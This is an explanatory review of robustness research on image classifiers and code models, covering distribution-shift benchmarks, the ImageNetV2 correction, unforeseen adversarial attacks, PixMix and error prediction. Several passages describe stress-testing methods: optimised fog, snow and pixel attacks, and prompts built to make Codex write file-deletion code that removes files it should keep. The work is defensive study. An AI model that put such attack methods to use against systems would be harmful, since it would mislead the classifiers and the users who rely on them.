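Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their tests. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 10.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R, which confirmed the main result. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

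The two sets of results are compatible. Distorting textures in training helps when the shift is in texture, and real blur is similar enough to artificial blur that the same methods work on both. Neither fact gives much reason to expect help with French shopfronts or with ordinary photographs from a new source. The claim that gains on synthetic shifts never transfer to natural ones is therefore false, but "resounding validation" was too strong for evidence from two datasets, one of which has only 1,000 blurry images.

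A much larger study supports this mixed conclusion. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) adapted more than 31,000 networks to new tasks and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. Ordinary accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy under a shift, and improving it never systematically reduced accuracy under the shift. But the linear relationship that Taori and colleagues had found appeared in only some pairs. In others, models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy differed widely under the shift. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images mostly tracked ordinary accuracy and added little information about real shifts.

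### The correction to ImageNetV2

Part of the evidence in this dispute came from ImageNetV2. Its makers had tried to match the difficulty of the original ImageNet test set, but classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to bias in the matching process. Steinhardt was a co-author, and the paper lists the Open Phil AI Fellowship among its funders.

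ImageNetV2 matched its pictures to those in the original ImageNet by selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that a picture shows the named object. Each estimate came from only about ten annotators, so chance could shift it noticeably. If eight of ten accept a picture from a raw pool of Flickr images, many of which fit their labels poorly, the true rate is probably below 80%. A picture from the original ImageNet has already passed a quality filter, so the same score is less likely to be an overestimate. Matching the two by score therefore produces a new test set that appears as clear as the original but is harder.

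Engstrom and colleagues showed the size of the effect in a simplified model. With n annotators per picture, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new set follows the original ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the raw pool. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread in the pool, and this β is unrelated to the curve above. If both are 2, ten annotators give 10/14, so about 29 percent of the new set is distributed like unfiltered Flickr images. The bias shrinks as n grows but never disappears.

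Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2's had been slightly higher in the earlier measurements. Reweighting the images to match the two datasets' newly measured selection frequencies reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Using a statistical model to correct for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. They thought differences between annotators might explain more of the drop.

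ImageNetV2 was therefore a milder shift than it had seemed, which left less lost accuracy for any robustness method to recover and makes it weaker evidence that classifiers are fragile. The correction does not restore the case for augmentation, because DeepAugment had also failed to help on ObjectNet, which it does not affect.

### Robustness or general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a further objection, that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capabilities. They use the title word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The group included people who had built the image benchmarks. Hendrycks is the last author, and Steven Basart had co-written both *Natural Adversarial Examples* and *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

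Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy to measure the general capability of image models. They ranked 63 classifiers by accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, and found a correlation of 97.9 percent between the two rankings, where 100 percent would mean identical order. By comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks for chat models had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. The researchers acknowledged that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but thought it no longer did. They did not test ImageNet-R.

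Adversarial examples gave a different result. Across a separate group of adversarially trained models, accuracy under a standard attack had a correlation of −41.8 percent with ordinary accuracy. The two figures are not quite comparable because the second group contains defences of many strengths. A stronger defence often lowers ordinary accuracy, which by itself would push the correlation down.

Ren and colleagues named three ways safetywashing arises. One is that researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Ren and colleagues gave no examples, but the charge matters to a funder that paid for robustness research to make AI safer.

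The 28.2 percent score for DeiT-base on ImageNet-A dates from about early 2021. Ren and colleagues ranked some models from 2023, such as DINOv2, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show how high the scores are. Exact scores for the vision models of 2025 and 2026 are unclear, but they are probably well above 28 percent on ImageNet-A, given how steeply scores rose with ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-R, the Instagram model had already reached about 76 percent accuracy by 2020. High scores today would not show that anyone had solved robustness, since larger models and broader training data could account for them.

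The best reply is that a correlation across many models does not explain how a particular method affects one model. DeepAugment and AugMix greatly improved a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R but not on ordinary images, so general capability, as Ren and colleagues measured it, cannot explain the gain. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers can control for capability by holding the model fixed, but objected that this norm is weak because developers raise their scores with bigger models once a benchmark becomes popular.

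The reply is weaker for ImageNet-A. With the model held fixed, augmentation added about five points at most, and the large gains came from better network designs. The benchmark was still useful in 2019, whatever later fixed the failure, because it showed that classifiers with 90 percent accuracy could fall to 2 percent on clear photographs, which nobody had measured before.

Ren and colleagues advised working on problems that will persist as models grow, much as Steinhardt had in the 2021 call for proposals.

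## Unforeseen attacks and predicting failure in advance

Attacks are deliberate, unlike the natural shifts in the image benchmarks, and an attacker can switch methods in response to a defence. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the paper most clearly tied to Open Philanthropy's funding, measures how well defences work when attackers do this.

### Testing a defence on other attacks

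Researchers usually tested adversarial training with the same kind of attack they had used in training. Kang and colleagues thought this made defences look better than they were, since real attackers may use methods a defence has not seen. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

Most defences of the time dealt with small changes to pixel values. An L∞ attack can alter every pixel, but each only up to a fixed limit. An L2 attack limits the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot if the rest stay nearly the same.

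Kang and colleagues reserved six other attacks for testing. L1 limits the sum of the changes, Elastic warps the picture, and JPEG alters its compressed form. Gabor covers the picture with striped noise, and Fog and Snow add weather effects. The researchers designed the last four themselves. In each of these, an optimiser searches for the details that mislead the model most, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Light snow optimised this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

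They scored a model against an attack A at six distortion sizes, ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>6</sub>:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε<sub>1</sub>) + … + Acc(A, ε<sub>6</sub>)] / [ATA(A, ε<sub>1</sub>) + … + ATA(A, ε<sub>6</sub>)]

UAR stands for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness. Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves at that size. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its designers had known about the attack. mUAR is the mean UAR over the six reserved attacks.

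As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model's accuracies in adversarial fog are 80, 70, 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, which add up to 250. Models trained on fog reach 85, 80, 75, 65, 55 and 40 percent, which add up to 400. The UAR for fog is 100 × 250/400, or 62.5. If the scores for the other five attacks are 40, 55, 60, 45 and 37.5, the mUAR is 50.

Testing with several distortion sizes matters because a defence can work against a weak attack and fail against a stronger one. One model trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist warping until the researchers increased the distortion.

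The main experiments used a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, with L∞ sizes on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel values.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | UAR for L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
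| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, size 16, and L2, size 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Strengthening L∞ training from size 8 to size 32 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A researcher who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked the defence that was worse on average against unforeseen attacks. A general loss of accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in mUAR, though it could explain some of it, since the stronger defence also did worse on unaltered pictures. L2 training at size 4,800 reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures even further, to 68.3 percent, and still had an mUAR of 50.5.

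The best L2-trained model scored 50.7. A model trained on both kinds of attack took twice as much computation and scored only 50.9. The best score against each attack was above 80, so training against the wrong attack left models much less protected than they could have been.

Methods without adversarial training helped less, but they reduced accuracy on ordinary images little or not at all. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures, which had helped a lot on ImageNet-R, raised a larger model's mUAR only from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither was useful against the JPEG attack, where scores stayed below 2.

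An average can overstate security because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. L2 training improved the scores for every attack except fog, so an attacker could use fog against that model even if its mUAR was good. The average is better suited to comparing how broadly different defences generalise, which was the researchers' aim.

### The 2023 version and later defences

A larger team, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, released an expanded benchmark in 2023. It had 19 attacks, 18 of them designed by the team. New ones included Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and Glitch, which shifts the colours in horizontal bands. The new main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. The team ran a study to check that people could still recognise the pictures at that strength.

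L2 training again beat L∞ training. A ResNet-50 scored 13.9 percent with L2 training, 10.0 percent with L∞ training and 1.6 percent without a defence. But DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled pictures, scored highest at 27.7 percent. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another modern classifier, scored 19.2 percent even though a standard L∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

This makes the benchmark more open to the safetywashing objection, since ordinary progress in computer vision raised the scores without any work on defences. It also makes L∞ accuracy a poor guide to how a model will handle other attacks. Even DINOv2, which had an accuracy of 86.1 percent on unaltered pictures, lost more than two-thirds of its correct answers under attack. In a separate comparison, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix that did so well on ImageNet-R raised a ResNet-50's score only from 1.0 to 1.8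 percent. Training a model to handle unusual textures evidently gives little protection against an attacker searching for the worst case.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) also studied the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They credited Kang and colleagues with the term "unforeseen attack" and defined it formally. Under their definition, an attacker is unforeseen if it can use every altered version of a picture that the defender trains against, as well as others.

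They then proved a limit on the harm from the extra alterations. If a model classifies a picture x from computed features h(x), its expected loss under T exceeds its expected loss under S by at most ρσV(h, T). The variation, V, is the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of a picture, averaged over pictures. The constants ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the final classifier can respond to a change.

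A defender can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty for variation under S, assuming that small variation there implies small variation under T. This assumption is the weak point, because a new attack might disturb features that the known one leaves alone. In 2023, Kang and colleagues tested the penalty on 100 ImageNet classes, together with a method that trains on changes a person would find hard to notice. The best UA2 score for conventional adversarial training was 22.6. The other method alone raised it to 26.2, and adding the penalty raised it to 29.5.

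It is unclear how the best vision models of 2026 would score on this benchmark. Researchers still reserve some attacks for testing, but they often choose them from a narrower range. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that cleans a picture before classification. Its designers tuned it on L∞ attacks and reported 65.11 percent accuracy under L1 attacks and 73.57 percent under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Those are good scores, but L1 and L2 attacks are similar to L∞ attacks and much less varied than fog, warping and snow.

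Detecting an attack may be easier than classifying the picture correctly. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained on two attacks and was 93.5 to 97.5 percent accurate on four others. *MAPE* (2026) instead varies the substitute model on which an attacker practises before attacking the real one. When the substitute was an unexpected type, two existing defences lost 5.32 and 6.9 points of accuracy, while the paper's own method lost 1.57.

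### Mixing photographs with fractals

In 2022 Steinhardt grouped three newer papers from his lab under robustness. All three came out during the main grant's term.

One of them, *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), introduced a training method meant to improve several kinds of reliability at once. It noted that earlier methods tended to improve one kind and harm another. Strong data augmentation, for example, often makes a classifier more accurate on distorted pictures but worse at noticing unfamiliar objects.

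PixMix blends training photographs with structurally complex pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images generated to excite a particular part of a neural network. Half the time, PixMix first applies an ordinary edit to the photograph, such as a rotation. It then mixes in other images up to four times, by addition or multiplication, using either a complex picture or another edited copy of the photograph each time. The label stays the same, so the classifier has to recognise the photograph's subject despite the added patterns.

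The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. The anomaly detection score measures how well the model separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, where 50 percent is chance.

| Measure | Standard training | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted pictures (%) | 50.0 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
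| Changes of label between nearly identical frames (%) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Calibration error (%) | 31.2 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| Anomaly detection (%, higher is better) | 77.7 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Error under L∞ attack (%) | 96.8 | 95.6 | 92.9 |

The improved calibration would make a system better at flagging when it needs help. The result in the last row is much less impressive, because a model that gets 93 percent of attacked pictures wrong is not secure. On full-sized ImageNet pictures, the same attack reduced every tested method to zero accuracy. Error on ImageNet-R also fell only modestly, from 63.8 to 60.1 percent.

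Hendrycks and colleagues argued that their pictures helped because they were complex. When they replaced them with 300,000 ordinary images from the internet, the error on corrupted pictures rose from 30.5 to 34.5 percent. Simpler black-and-white fractals gave an error of 33.9 percent. Steinhardt speculated that complexity might matter for controlling AI systems generally, since simple training signals may leave too much of a system's behaviour undetermined, but the fractal results don't test that idea.

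PixMix was more useful against attackers when combined with adversarial training. In the 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, UA2 was 15.0 percent with PixMix alone, 37.3 percent with L∞ training alone, and 45.1 percent with both. Combining them also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 91.4 percent, from 89.3 percent with L∞ training alone.

*MoireDB* (2025) notes that some of the fractal art is under copyright, which makes commercial use doubtful, and proposes replacing it with interference patterns generated from formulas. The National Science Foundation lists *PixMix* under the same award as *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

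### Estimating errors without labels

A hospital that buys an image classifier may have thousands of its own scans but no correct labels for them. It would like to know how often the classifier will be wrong before relying on it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, developed a method for this situation, ProjNorm. It has three steps:

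1. Use the classifier to label the new inputs, mistakes included.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network that the classifier started from, and train it on those labels.
3. Train another fresh copy on the same number of examples from the original training data, and measure the distance between the two networks' parameters, ‖θ<sub>ref</sub> − θ̃‖<sub>2</sub>.

The two copies should end up similar if the new inputs resemble the old ones. If the inputs have little in common, the copy trained on the new ones recovers less of what the classifier learned and ends up further from the other copy, so a larger distance predicts more errors.

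Most earlier methods looked at the classifier's confidence in its answers. Yu and colleagues used a simple linear model to explain why that can fail. Let θ* be the true rule and P the projection onto directions that occur in the training data. Training recovers only Pθ*, so the average squared error on m new inputs X̃ is

(1/m)‖X̃(I − P)θ*‖²,

which depends entirely on the part of the rule that the model never learned. The model's answers, X̃Pθ*, contain no information about that part. A classifier that has only ever seen summer birds might be fully confident about a winter bird because it ignores everything new in the picture.

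The researchers tested ProjNorm on CIFAR images with 18 types of corruption at five strengths, and on language tasks. They used R² to measure how closely predictions followed actual errors, with 1 being a perfect fit. On CIFAR-100, ProjNorm averaged 0.972, and the best earlier method, which uses confidence, averaged 0.939. On the language tasks, the figures were 0.603 and 0.522. Most of the advantage came from severe shifts, where the confidence methods predicted too few errors.

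Adversarial examples were a harder test. When an attack made the classifier wrong every time, ProjNorm predicted an error rate of 28.1 percent. Other methods predicted rates below zero, so ProjNorm did detect a problem, but an operator who relied on its estimate would have greatly underestimated the error.

The method also needs about 1,000 new inputs; with 100, its R² on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.466. It predicts too many errors when only the mix of classes has changed, because it reacts to any difference, including harmless ones. To convert the distance into an error rate, Yu and colleagues had to fit a line using corrupted pictures whose labels they knew. ProjNorm gives a warning only once inputs from the new setting are available, which is later than a developer would like.

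Later methods have outperformed ProjNorm on the standard tests. In *MANO* (2024), a method based on the size of the matrix of the model's outputs averaged an R² of 0.996 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, against 0.947 for ProjNorm. This is surprising given the linear argument, because the newer method also relies on the outputs. The likely explanation is that the corruptions were mild enough for the outputs to change in informative ways, and that the linear example describes an extreme case.

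However, near-perfect scores on artificial corruptions do not reliably predict scores on natural shifts. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) includes results for Nuclear Norm, another output-based method. Its average R² was 0.977 on CIFAR-100 but 0.730 on Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles. Yu and colleagues named no funder in their acknowledgements.

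### Predictable mistakes in code

Steinhardt argued that an error rate is not enough for a model that writes programs. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) instead tried to predict the kind of mistake a model would make. They took well-known biases in human judgement, guessed what similar errors would look like in code, and wrote prompts to provoke those errors. They mainly studied OpenAI's Codex and tested Salesforce's CodeGen on some of the same problems.

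One guess about how models would fail came from the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes people's decisions. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated, unfinished function before each of 164 programming problems. When that function ended with a line marking it as unimplemented, Codex's success rate fell from 32.9 to 2.4 percent, and Codex copied the line into 91.7 percent of its answers. CodeGen behaved similarly.

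The researchers also drew on anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. They gave Codex a wrong solution that resembled the right one, and Codex often mixed the two. When the prompt also included the start of a correct solution, 32 to 61 percent of Codex's answers contained a telltale loop from the wrong one.

People also overestimate how common something is if examples come easily to mind. Programmers often square numbers and then add them, but less often add first and then square. When Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for operations in the less common order, its accuracy fell from 50 to 17 percent. In three-quarters of the errors caused by the reversal, Codex had written the more common version.

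The largest effect came from attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Codex could write a function that added its inputs, but when the prompt asked for a misleading name such as "product_plus_2", its accuracy fell from 100 percent to under 5 percent. It usually wrote the function the name described.

Jones and Steinhardt used the same idea to look for harmful errors. They asked Codex to write programs that would delete every file that imported all of the packages named in the prompt, and guessed that the programs would check for only some of them. When the prompt named one or two packages, 90 percent of the programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80 percent of the prompts produced a program that deleted files it should have kept, an error that a user who tested only simple requests would have missed.

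Jones and Steinhardt suggested that Codex made some of the errors because a model trained to continue code from GitHub will repeat patterns that are common there. The results do not show that Codex reasoned like a person, but human biases were still useful for guessing how it would fail. The researchers specified each error before looking for it and found most of them at high rates. Their evidence from GPT-3, a general language model, was weaker. Its numerical estimates moved towards a suggested figure in 28.6 to 42.9 percent of cases, but there were only 14 questions and about 41 percent of the answers were gibberish.

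The failure rates come from deliberately awkward prompts, not normal use, and Codex is far behind current code models, so it is unclear how often today's models make the same mistakes. The procedure is easier to reuse than the numbers because it needs no access to a model's internals or training data. The same National Science Foundation award supported both this work and PixMix.

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can withstand attacks that were not used in training, as Kang and colleagues did for images. *AutoRAS* (2026) describes a system that learns how to arrange agents and safety checks to withstand attacks. On a general-knowledge test, it scored 82.35 under the original attack and 81.17 and 81.70 under two variants not used in training. On a second test, its score fell from 88.75 to 86.25 and 85.00. The variants were stronger forms of familiar attack types, so this was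 an easier test of generalisation than going from L∞ attacks to fog.
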